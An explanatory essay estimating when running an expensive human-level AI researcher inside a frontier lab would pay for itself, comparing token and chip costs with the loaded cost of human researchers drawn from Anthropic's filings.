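# When an expensive AI researcher pays for itself inside a frontier lab

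## The question and what an answer needs

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. They employ researchers and engineers to make each model better than the last, and are trying to build AI systems that can do the same job. The first such system may be expensive to run, possibly costing more per hour than a person. A lab could still gain by running a few copies on its own research if the results were worth more than the computing bill.

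### The work, and why running a model costs money

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI research as a cycle in which researchers form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the result and start again. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would teach a model more for the same money. She writes the code, trains one small model on each mix and compares their scores on a test. If the new mix scores higher, she repeats the comparison at larger sizes before anyone risks a big training run on it. Engineers build and speed up the software that spreads such runs across thousands of chips. Typing code is a smaller part of the job than outsiders might guess. Sholto Douglas, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in the article, described having long lists of ideas, many of which fail, and thinking hard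 about why. A human-level system here means one that can do all this computer-based work about as well as a skilled researcher or engineer.

Training a model and running it are separate expenses. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data. The economic model *GATE* (2025) treats it as a fixed cost that a developer pays once, after which the developer can copy the finished model onto any number of machines without training it again. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which costs money every time. An instance is one running copy of a model at work on a task. The output comes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Many AI companies charge customers by the token, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as a way of accounting for the computing behind each answer.

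Most of that money goes on chips. In early 2025, Inference Magazine estimated that owning a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips cost about $1.6 billion a year, or roughly $1.80 per chip per hour. Electricity was only 10 to 15% of that cost, so an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one. An instance ties up a share of these chips for as long as it works, so its cost rises with its running time.

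But an hour of chip time differs from an hour's worth of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared the two for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2025. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $1 to $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. But GPT-5 could not do a researcher's whole job, and people have disagreed for years about how much it would cost to run a system that could.

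### The cheap-copies argument

The older view was that such a system would be cheap almost from its first day. This view grew out of a forecasting exercise by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one whose many running copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Running the model at human speed would take about 10^16 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Training it would take far more computation, with a median between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP under the hypotheses to which she gave most weight.

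In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra attributed the gap to earlier forecasters, such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, underestimating the cost of finding the right program to run. They had looked for the date when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. In Cotra's framework, finding the program costs much more than running it afterwards.

Her colleague Holden Karnofsky turned the gap into a headcount in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The sum is a single division:

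10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever had the computing power to create the system could therefore use the same power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky noted that that many copies would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and run more copies.

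The division is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. Using Cotra's own figure for the compute needed to run one copy and the low end of her range for training compute, it gives about 32 million copies. Her framework also included a "lifetime anchor", which equates training compute with the computation a brain performs while growing up. Epoch AI's summary of the framework puts the median for that anchor at about 10^28 FLOP, which reduces the result to about 32,000 copies. Cotra thought this anchor unlikely and gave it a weight of 5%, but she told Filan that her training estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so no single headcount is reliable.

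The general idea still lasted. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more modest in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### The case for a costly first system

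Karnofsky's calculation assumes that a human-level copy costs little to run. In September 2024, OpenAI gave people a reason to doubt that when it announced o1, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose as it used more computing per problem. A developer could now pay for extra ability when a model was used, as well as during training.

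In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how this would change the number of copies a lab could run. He argued that if a lab reaches some level of ability by scaling up inference a hundredfold, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so Karnofsky's 300 million would shrink to 3 million. Ord pointed out that OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, and a factor of that size would leave 30,000 copies. The cost of each copy rises by up to the same factor. Ord concluded that there might then be an initial period in which human-level AI exists but costs more than the equivalent human labour.

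In a later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that ten times more inference can improve performance about as much as three to ten times more training, but that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. A lab therefore cannot bring a weak model to human level just by spending more on inference, though it can probably reach a given level somewhat early, at a high price. Ord also concedes that "human-level" is imprecise, because AI already beats people at some tasks and is much worse than them at others. He therefore takes one job at a time and asks whether the first system to do that job better than people will cost more or less than their wages.

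The evidence from actual models is mixed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read hourly costs off a chart by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The chart puts human software engineers at $120 an hour. On the longest tasks it could complete half the time, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 for each hour of human work it replaced, while xAI's Grok 4 at its most economical cost 40 cents. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and might be several times too high. The method probably also overstates costs, because it divides the budget needed to reach a given task length by that length, and the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks as well as the typical ones. Epoch AI puts an hour's work by GPT-5 at $1 to $10, far below the human rate. On this evidence, a first system could cost more than a person, but this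 is far from certain.

An expensive AI researcher may not stay expensive. Inference Magazine cites a roughly 240-fold fall in token prices for GPT-4-class models over two years, though it says part of the early price may have been a way of rationing scarce chips. At that pace, a system that cost ten times a human researcher's wage would match the wage in about ten months. A lab considering such a system is therefore partly deciding whether having it those months earlier is worth the extra money.

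### Why a lab might be the first buyer

Ord imagined that a very costly system would first go to safety researchers, who could study it, and to world leaders, who could see it demonstrated. The lab's own research department is at least as likely to be an early user.

Frontier lab staff earn between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, according to Inference Magazine, so the gap between the cost of an expensive AI and the wage of a human is smaller there than in most offices. Staff are also scarce. Epoch AI puts the combined headcount of the frontier labs at around 10,000, and not all of those people do research. When a lab cannot find another good researcher, the alternative to using the AI is leaving the job unfilled, so a researcher's wage is no longer the right comparison for the AI's cost.

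The value of a discovery also depends on how much computing the lab can apply it to. OpenAI's spending on compute had reached $13 billion a year by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. A discovery that made all of that computing 1% more productive would be worth $130 million a year. A smaller firm could make the same discovery with the same AI and gain almost nothing, because it has so little computing. The lab can also use the AI sooner because, as *GATE* notes, developers can put early versions of a model to work while training continues, well before any customer can buy it.

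Labs already use AI labour for research on a noticeable scale. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Both figures are at API prices, the published rates that outside customers pay. These agents assist human researchers rather than replace them. The heavy spending shows that a lab will tolerate running costs that most employers would refuse, but it does not prove that the spending pays for itself.

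### Five copies or five million

Arguments about expensive AI often confuse whether a system is cheap enough to run millions of copies with whether five copies would pay for themselves, even though the two questions can have opposite answers.

Suppose each instance of an AI system uses 100 chips. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five instances would use 500 of them, less than a twentieth of one percent. A million instances would need 100 million chips, about 90 times the company's total. OpenAI could not run millions of instances, but it could easily run five, and whether those five would be worth running depends on what they produce.

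The question about millions matters for economic growth and the overall speed of AI progress, and it is hard to answer even for existing models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only on tasks that AI could already do. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day's human work. An eight-hour workday comes to about 240,000 tokens based on the speed of human thought, but between 800,000 and 8 million based on what GPT-5 used on METR's tasks.

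Inference Magazine objects to the idea of running millions of copies of an AI researcher on the training cluster, because copies that filled the cluster would leave no room to train the next model. Its rough guess is that a lab uses about 60% of its computing for customers, 20% for its largest training run, 10% for experiments and 10% for everything else. The copies would compete for chips with experiments, which labs are short of. Douglas thought that Google's Gemini programme might move five times faster with ten times the compute. Inference Magazine concludes that a lab should run zero copies if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

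This objection is strong against millions of copies but much weaker against five, because the 500 chips in the example are under half a percent of even that small experimental share. It also assumes that the AI would contribute ideas, when a lab could equally have it make existing experiments run on less compute. The objection still has some force, because five more researchers, human or artificial, will want to run their own experiments, and the chips for those will have to come from someone else's experiments.

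Comparing the AI's hourly cost with a wage is also not enough to answer the question. An AI that costs twice the wage pays for itself if its work is worth three times the wage to the lab. Even at half the wage, an AI loses money if it fails often and takes up a senior colleague's time.

The estimate starts with what the lab pays for an hour of the AI's work and an hour of a researcher's time. It then corrects the AI's figure for failed attempts and human supervision, and adds the cost of experiments. Comparing the total with the value of the work gives the break-even price, the highest hourly cost at which running the AI leaves the lab no worse off. A lab can use that price to choose the tasks where the AI pays for itself first and to decide when to stop spending, and an outsider can compare the result with what labs actually spend.

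## Estimating what an hour of the AI's work costs

An hour of the AI's work means an hour of clock time in which the system does one researcher's job. The hourly cost is the cost of running all the instances that job requires, whether that is one instance or a team of ten. A fast system may do several hours' worth of human work in that time, which lowers the cost of a finished task but doesn't change the hourly cost.

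An outsider can estimate the rate by counting tokens:

hourly cost = tokens per hour × price per token

A lab can also count chips, because it knows how its model runs on its own machines:

hourly cost = chips per instance × hourly cost of a chip

### Counting tokens

The first formula needs some care because tokens come at several prices. An AI agent works in steps: it opens a file, edits the code, runs a test, looks at the result. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the agent's software sends it the whole session so far each time. To avoid processing the same text from scratch, providers store what the model has already processed in a cache and charge less for reusing it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) separates the resulting bill into four kinds of token:

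- output tokens, which the model writes
- cache reads, which are old text that the model takes from the cache
- cache writes, which are new text that the provider processes and stores
- uncached input, which is text that the provider processes at the full input price

The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost almost the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cache reads. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, with cache reads at $0.40 and cache writes at $10 for 30-minute storage. Anthropic's rate card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, sets the price of a five-minute cache write at 1.25 times the input price. At that ratio, a cache write on Fable 5.2 would also cost $10 per million tokens.

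The cost also depends on how many tokens of each kind the agent uses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work used 993 million tokens, of which the models wrote 3.6 million. For every token they wrote, the models read about 260 from the cache, and the provider added about 13 to it. Uncached input was negligible.

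Two large projects at Anthropic give an idea of how fast an agent writes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 agents for two weeks. They produced 140 million output tokens, or about 26,000 an hour per agent if all of them ran day and night. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) used up to 64 agents at a time over 11 days to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Willison (2026) gives the output as 690 million tokens, which is about 41,000 an hour per agent if all 64 ran throughout, and more if they did not.

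A busy instance might therefore write 40,000 tokens an hour. With the engineer's pattern of re-reading, the bill at standard API prices is:

| Kind of token | Tokens per hour | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 40,000 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Cache reads | 10,400,000 | $2.08 | $4.16 |
| Cache writes | 534,000 | $5.34 | $5.34 |
| Uncached input | 2,000 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total | about 11 million | $9.04 | $11.12 |

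One instance of either model costs about $10 an hour. Output accounts for only $1.60 of that, so an estimate based on output alone would miss more than four-fifths of the cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that input was the main cost, even with caching, when eight models worked on 500 bug-fixing problems from real software projects. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code.

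Actual bills are close to this figure. Carlini's project cost just under $20,000, or about $3.70 per agent-hour. Willison puts the Bun rewrite at around $165,000 at API prices, or about $9.80 per agent-hour if all 64 agents ran throughout. Both projects used older models with somewhat different prices.

Cache writes are the largest item in the table and also the least certain. A typical call to the model in the engineer's sessions added only 804 new tokens, but the average was about 13,000. A minority of calls must have stored a lot of text at once, perhaps because the saved copy had expired while the engineer was doing something else. An instance that worked without pauses might avoid much of this. If it made only typical calls, it would cost about $5.60 an hour on Fable 5.2.

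Long sessions raise the cost. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the model read about 70,000 cached tokens per step in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. When a request to GPT-6.2 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI also doubles the input and cache prices for that request and raises the output price by half, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. At those prices, cache reads for a single step would go from about 3 cents early in the session to 30 cents at the end. Starting each task in a fresh session would have cut the engineer's cache reads by 76%, though the agent may have to look up some information again.

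Anyone estimating cost from an agent's logs should also check that the logs include all the tokens its helpers used. Claude Code can pass part of a task to a second instance of itself, and the main log recorded only that helper's last call to the model. Across 106 such cases, the main log recorded 6 million of the 60 million tokens the helpers used.

Costs also vary between runs. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt every problem four times, and the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. An hourly rate is therefore only useful as an average over many hours.

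### An older estimate, at speaking speed

When GPT-4 was still the model to compare against, a commenter on an online forum worked out what a human-level successor might cost to run. The commenter took a training cost in the tens of billions of dollars, about 300 times GPT-4's, and assumed that the price of running the model would rise by the same factor. For the number of tokens, the commenter treated a model's output as a stream of consciousness and used the speed at which people talk:

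$0.06 × 300 = $18 per 1,000 output tokens

130 words a minute × 60 minutes ÷ ¾ word per token = 10,400 tokens an hour

10.4 × $18 = about $187 an hour

The commenter said that these assumptions leaned high, and the first one does. Someone replied at the time that a developer using 300 times more computing for training would put only part of it into a bigger model, perhaps one 15 times larger, and use the rest to train on more data. Because the cost of each token depends mainly on model size, the replier lowered the estimate to about $15 an hour, though strict division gives a little over $9.

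Prices have turned out even lower. The estimate of $18 per 1,000 tokens equals $18,000 per million, 450 times the current price of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The speaking-speed assumption, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. An agent that writes 40,000 tokens an hour produces about four times as much text as a person talking without a pause, because it writes out its reasoning, its code and its instructions to other programs. The estimate also left out reading. A person can read a file once and keep thinking about it, but an agent is charged a small amount for the same file at every step. At today's output price, a model writing at speaking speed would cost 42 cents an hour. An agent with the token pattern in the table would cost about $4,000 an hour if all its prices were 450 times higher.

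So the $187 figure looked plausible because two large errors partly cancelled out. Correcting only the price would make AI labour look almost free, while correcting only the token count would make it look absurdly expensive.

### Counting chips

A model that a lab has just finished training has no API price, so the lab has to count chips. Suppose, as before, that an instance uses 100 chips and that each costs $1.80 an hour to own:

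100 chips × $1.80 = $180 an hour

That is the cost if the instance has all 100 chips to itself. It takes many chips just to hold a large model, but the same chips can usually serve several instances at once. If 20 instances share the 100 chips, each uses the equivalent of 5 chips and costs $9 an hour, about the same as Fable 5.2 at API prices. The lab should also count only the time an instance is using the chips, because they can do other work while the instance waits for an experiment to finish.

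Long sessions cost more by this method too. To write each new token, the model has to read all the text in its current session. Vartziotis and colleagues timed three openly available models and found that the time per token grew almost linearly with the amount of text, so an instance with a long history occupies its chips for longer. Caching removes only some of this work. For a typical call, the same researchers estimate that reading the saved text uses 3.7 watt-hours and that processing it afresh would add 9.3. These figures are rough because the researchers fitted their energy model to much shorter texts.

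### Which price to use

The chip calculation used the cost of owning a chip, and the token calculation used the price that customers pay. A lab that runs the AI on its own research might use either of these, or the opportunity cost of compute, which is what the chips would have earned or achieved in their best alternative use. The right choice depends on what the lab would do with the chips if it did not run the AI researcher.

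The API price is the right measure of cost for a company that buys the model from someone else. It is also a fair measure for a lab that would otherwise sell the same tokens to customers, because the lab gives up that revenue. Anyone can look up the price, which is why OpenAI could use it to value its researchers' daily use of agents.

The lab's own serving cost is the right estimate when the lab can get more chips at the going rate, because running the AI then takes nothing away from other work. If chips are idle, running the AI adds only the cost of electricity. That is about 18 to 27 cents per chip-hour on Inference Magazine's figures, so an instance using 5 idle chips would cost roughly a dollar an hour.

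Opportunity cost is the right figure when every chip is busy and the lab cannot get more for months. Suppose the same 5 chips, which cost $9 an hour, could earn $30 an hour from customers or run an experiment that the lab values at $50 an hour. An hour of the AI's work then costs the lab $50, the value of the experiment it gives up. The $9 doesn't affect the choice, because the lab pays it either way.

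In a well-supplied market this gap would not last. A lab would keep buying chips until the last one was worth only what it cost, and opportunity cost would fall to $1.80 per chip-hour. When chips are scarce, the lab has to stop buying while another chip would still be worth much more than its price. The API price may also be below the opportunity cost. If a lab limits customers' usage instead of charging them more, some of them would pay more than the listed price for the chips that the AI researcher uses.

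A small deployment, such as five instances on 25 chips, needs to displace only the least valuable work the lab is doing. It can also choose its hours, including nights. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight, which suggests that its chips are worth less at some times than at others.

OpenAI had an unplanned test of this on August 7, 2026, when early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led the company to restrict it to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models in the following week and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline. Those percentages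 imply that the other models had started with nearly three times as many of these chips as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

Within a week, then, researchers had found other work for most of the chips, though OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models. A lab like this would be wrong to treat compute as free just because one project has stopped needing it. But we can't tell from this episode what the new work was worth in dollars. Researchers presumably preferred the Astra runs while they could have them, so the replacement work was probably worth less, and the cost of an AI researcher depends heavily on how much less.

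### Four prices for a system that does not exist yet

No one knows what the first human-level system will cost per hour. Its price depends on how many tokens it uses, what each token costs, how many instances the job takes and how scarce chips are at the time. Because these factors multiply, ten instances that each used three times as many tokens as one of today's agents, at three times the price per token, would together cost about 90 times as much as that agent.

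Four round figures cover most of the plausible range. The table shows how many chips each would pay for at $1.80 an hour, and the annual cost of running five such systems continuously.

| Cost per hour | Chips per system | Five systems for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | about 6 | $440,000 |
| $100 | about 56 | $4.4 million |
| $1,000 | about 560 | $44 million |
| $10,000 | about 5,600 | $440 million |

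At $10 an hour, the first human-level system would be a single instance that works much like Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do now, at about the same price per token. Better training would have to close the gap between these models and a skilled researcher, without a large increase in computing per answer.

The AI's work could cost $100 an hour with only a moderately more elaborate setup. In the Bun project, at least two instances checked the work of every instance that wrote code, and Carlini's 16 agents together cost about $60 an hour. A team of about ten instances could reach $100 at today's prices, as could one instance of a model ten times as expensive per token. Some evidence suggests that a model gets much more expensive near the limit of its abilities. Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, where the hours are the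 time a human would need, not the time the model runs. Whether such costs are rising from one model to the next is disputed.

An hour of the AI's work would cost $1,000 only if one researcher's job took something like a hundred of today's instances, or if chips were so scarce that a system costing $100 an hour to serve displaced work worth ten times that. Labs already run teams on this scale. The Bun rewrite cost about $625 an hour for the whole team. Anthropic used dozens of agents for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing about six billion output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, the output alone would cost about $900 an hour. With as much re-reading as in the Bun project or the engineer's sessions, the total would be roughly $3,000 to $5,000 an hour. But these teams did far more in an hour than one researcher could, so their costs are not estimates of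 what a lab must spend to match one person.

The $10,000 system would have to use about a thousand of today's instances to do one person's work. That could happen if a model reached human quality only by making a huge number of attempts and discarding nearly all of them. Running that many instances together is technically possible, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand helper instances. Five such systems would occupy about 28,000 chips. That is around 2.5% of the chips Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in late 2025, and about a quarter of the share Inference Magazine guessed a lab sets aside for experiments. Even a handful of these AI researchers would therefore noticeably crowd out other research.

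Token prices are still falling, so the first price will probably not last. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the output price by a fifth and the price of cache reads, which agents use most, by 60%. The tokens used in the Bun rewrite cost $165,000, but only months later the same tokens would cost about $89,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. If prices kept falling like that, a system that started at $1,000 an hour could cost close to half as much within a year while using just as many tokens.

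## Estimating what a researcher costs

Whether $100 or $1,000 an hour is a high price for an AI researcher depends on the loaded cost of a human one, which is everything an employer pays for a worker: salary, bonus, benefits, payroll tax and stock. Few labs publish enough to calculate this. Anthropic had to because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 2, 2026, it added its third-quarter results to the registration statement that US regulators require before such a sale.

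### From a quarterly bill to an hourly rate

Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost it just over $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $322,000 each, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). The total covers every part of the loaded cost. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives the average as $106,920 a month. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, the calculation is:

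$322,000 × 4 quarters = about $1.29 million a year

$1.29 million ÷ 2,000 hours = $645 an hour

That is an average over everyone at the company, including its lawyers and sales staff, and researchers probably cost more. If a quarter of the staff were researchers and each cost twice as much as a colleague in another job, a researcher would cost about $2.06 million a year, or $1,030 an hour. If each cost three times as much, the rate would be $1,290 an hour.

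The average is also slightly too low because it divides a whole quarter's costs by the number of people employed on the last day. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew at a steady rate after that, it had about 4,700 on average during the third quarter, and each cost about $725 an hour.

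The calculation assumes 50 weeks of 40 hours. A researcher who worked 60 hours a week for the same pay would cost only $430 an hour.

Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's bill, or about $415 of the $645 hourly cost. The remaining $230 covered salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax. So nearly two-thirds of the hourly cost is an accountant's estimate of the shares' value, which the company did not pay in cash.

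The estimate excludes a charge of about $2 billion that the research firm Sacra reports Anthropic also recorded in the third quarter for matching charitable donations. The personnel bill can't include this charge, because the charge is larger than the whole bill. If the donors were mostly employees, the matching is a kind of benefit, and counting it would raise the average to about $1,400 an hour. But it is reasonable to leave it out, because it probably reflects how much their old shares had risen more than the work they did that quarter.

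### Cheaper and more expensive researchers

A junior AI researcher might start on a salary of about $300,000, or $150 an hour, which is close to the $120 an hour for software engineers in the chart Ord used. Neither figure is a fully loaded cost at a frontier lab. Most of the gap between $150 and $645 is stock. Without stock, Anthropic's average employee costs only about 50% more than the junior researcher's salary.

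The packages Meta offered in the summer of 2025, when it was trying to catch up with other labs, are at the other extreme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, with even more in annual pay. Meta replied that $100 million was the total package, and that only a few leadership posts came with one that large. Both statements appear in 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), which reports that Jiahui Yu, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI as a researcher, was leaving after 14 months. The article describes Yu as a likely recipient of one of these packages, but this is a guess.

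The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth up to $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and announced his departure in September 2026. Kabir says Meta recruited him with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, but seems to confuse the offer he refused with the one he accepted. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, mentions his reputation as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry, but there is no public evidence that Meta ever paid a researcher $1.5 billion.

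The $100 million package is a safer upper benchmark, since Meta acknowledged offering a few. If a researcher earned it evenly over four years, the lab would pay $12,500 an hour. If the lab paid it all at the start and the researcher left after 14 months, the lab would have paid about $43,000 an hour. This is why labs usually spread such payments out.

### How the benchmark changes the answer

The cost ratio is the AI's inference cost for a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. The table below compares three of the AI prices from the previous section with four human benchmarks. For now, it assumes that an hour of the AI's work replaces an hour of a person's, with no failures or supervision.

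| Human benchmark | Cost per hour | AI at $100 | AI at $1,000 | AI at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, salary only | $150 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 67 |
| Anthropic average, without stock | $230 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Anthropic average, with stock | $645 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| $100 million over four years | $12,500 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

At $100 an hour, the AI is cheaper than any of these people, so the choice of benchmark hardly matters. At $1,000 an hour, whether the AI looks expensive or cheap depends on the benchmark. It costs nearly seven times the junior researcher's salary, but only 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's average employee and less than a tenth as much as the star recruit.

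A lab should compare the AI with the person it would otherwise employ for the same work. If the AI cleans data and reruns tests, that person is a junior researcher, and the lab should use loaded cost rather than salary, since stock might easily double or triple the $150. The star's row is useful only if the AI can do what the lab hired the star to do. Meta said that its biggest packages were for leadership posts, and a leader sets a team's direction and attracts other good people as well as doing research. A system needs to do only the computer-based part of the job to count as human-level.

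For a typical member of a research team, $645 is the best of the four estimates. It comes from a real lab's accounts and includes stock. It is more likely to be too low than too high, so if anything it makes the AI look slightly worse than it is.

### What the stock really costs

US accounting rules generally require a company to value a stock award on the day it grants the award. The company then spreads that cost over the years in which the employee earns the shares, and it doesn't revise the figure if the share price rises. An employee who received $1 million of stock may therefore end up with $10 million while the accounts still show a cost of $1 million.

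Something like this happened at Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in mid-2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Some of the increase was the new investors' money, but most was a higher valuation of the existing business.

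If the shares rose in value by about half, the average employee's stock would be worth about $620 an hour instead of $415, and the total would be about $850. Many employees received their shares much earlier, when the company was worth far less. For someone whose stock had risen tenfold since the grant, the total would be about $4,400 an hour by the same calculation.

*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) values the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion at the offering price, or roughly $44 million each. This average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because more than four-fifths of the staff joined after 2024, while at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. If the $232 billion includes the seven co-founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, everyone else holds about $17.5 million on average.

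These holdings can also change in value quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The closing price was 17% above the offering price, which added about $40 billion to the employees' holdings. That gain was about eight times Anthropic's personnel costs for the first nine months of the year, which were $4.8 billion.

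The offering also brought costs into the accounts that the third-quarter figure had left out. Some employees held restricted stock units, which are shares promised on certain conditions. For early employees, one condition was that the company went public. TecStudio's *Documento da Anthropic revela gasto de US$ 107 mil por mês* (2026) reports a warning in the filing that completing the offering would trigger billions of dollars in stock costs on the first day. Much of that cost was presumably for work done in earlier quarters, whose personnel bills had not included it.

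For a new hire, a lab should use the shares' value on the day of the grant, because it could have sold the same shares to investors for $1 million and paid the researcher in cash. If the shares later triple, the gain goes to the researcher instead of the investors, but the lab is no worse off than if it had sold them. If the lab's managers have good reason to think that investors are undervaluing it, however, the grant costs more than the accounts show.

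For someone who already works at the lab, the current share price matters more. Keeping that person for another year costs the lab the shares they will earn in that year, at their current value. If a grant of $1 million a year has tripled in value, the researcher now costs $3 million a year in stock, and the lab should use that figure when deciding whether to keep the person or use an AI. Shares the researcher has already earned don't count, because the lab can't get them back, so a $44 million holding doesn't show what the next hour of work will cost.

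### Why a researcher may be worth more than their pay

There are good reasons to expect a researcher's work to be worth more to the lab than the pay.

A lab has reason to hire someone only if it expects the work to be worth at least what it pays, so pay is a rough minimum for the value the lab expected. Some hires turn out badly, so the work is worth that much only on average, and only by the lab's own estimate. In a textbook labour market, the last person hired would be worth little more than their pay, because the employer would keep hiring until one more worker was worth only the wage.

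Frontier labs may have to stop hiring long before that point, because adding researchers can raise everyone else's pay. Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers at $2 million a year each. To attract ten more, it has to offer $2.2 million each, and the first 100 then demand the same.

Before: 100 × $2 million = $200 million

After: 110 × $2.2 million = $242 million

The ten new researchers cost an extra $42 million, or $4.2 million each, although each takes home only $2.2 million. If each would add $4 million of value, the lab is right not to hire them. An AI that did the same work would be worth up to $4 million a year, or $2,000 an hour, because no one asks for a raise when the lab starts another instance. The lab would therefore gain by paying $1,500 an hour for the AI, even though a new researcher would earn only $1,100 an hour.

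Sometimes more money doesn't get a lab another researcher. Tulloch at first turned down an offer of up to $1.5 billion. Anthropic wrote in its filing that talent density matters more than headcount. A lab that believes this can't replace one outstanding researcher with three average ones, however much it spends.

Output is also very unequal. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total improvement. Pay is unequal too, but a lab often learns who the best researchers are only after hiring them, when it may have already agreed their pay.

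Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion in the third quarter. A discovery that made this computing 1% more productive, as in the earlier OpenAI example, would be worth about $99 million a quarter, as much as 300 average employees cost. That figure is on the high side because it is based on one idea improving all of the company's computing. It also excludes the compute each researcher uses for experiments, which can cost more than the researcher.

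Revenue per employee is a more common way to make the same argument, but a weaker one, because part of the revenue has to pay for chips. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the year to September 2026, about five times the average employee's cost. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $17 billion. Subtracting compute and infrastructure costs leaves about $7.1 billion, or $1.3 million per employee for the quarter, still four times what each employee cost.

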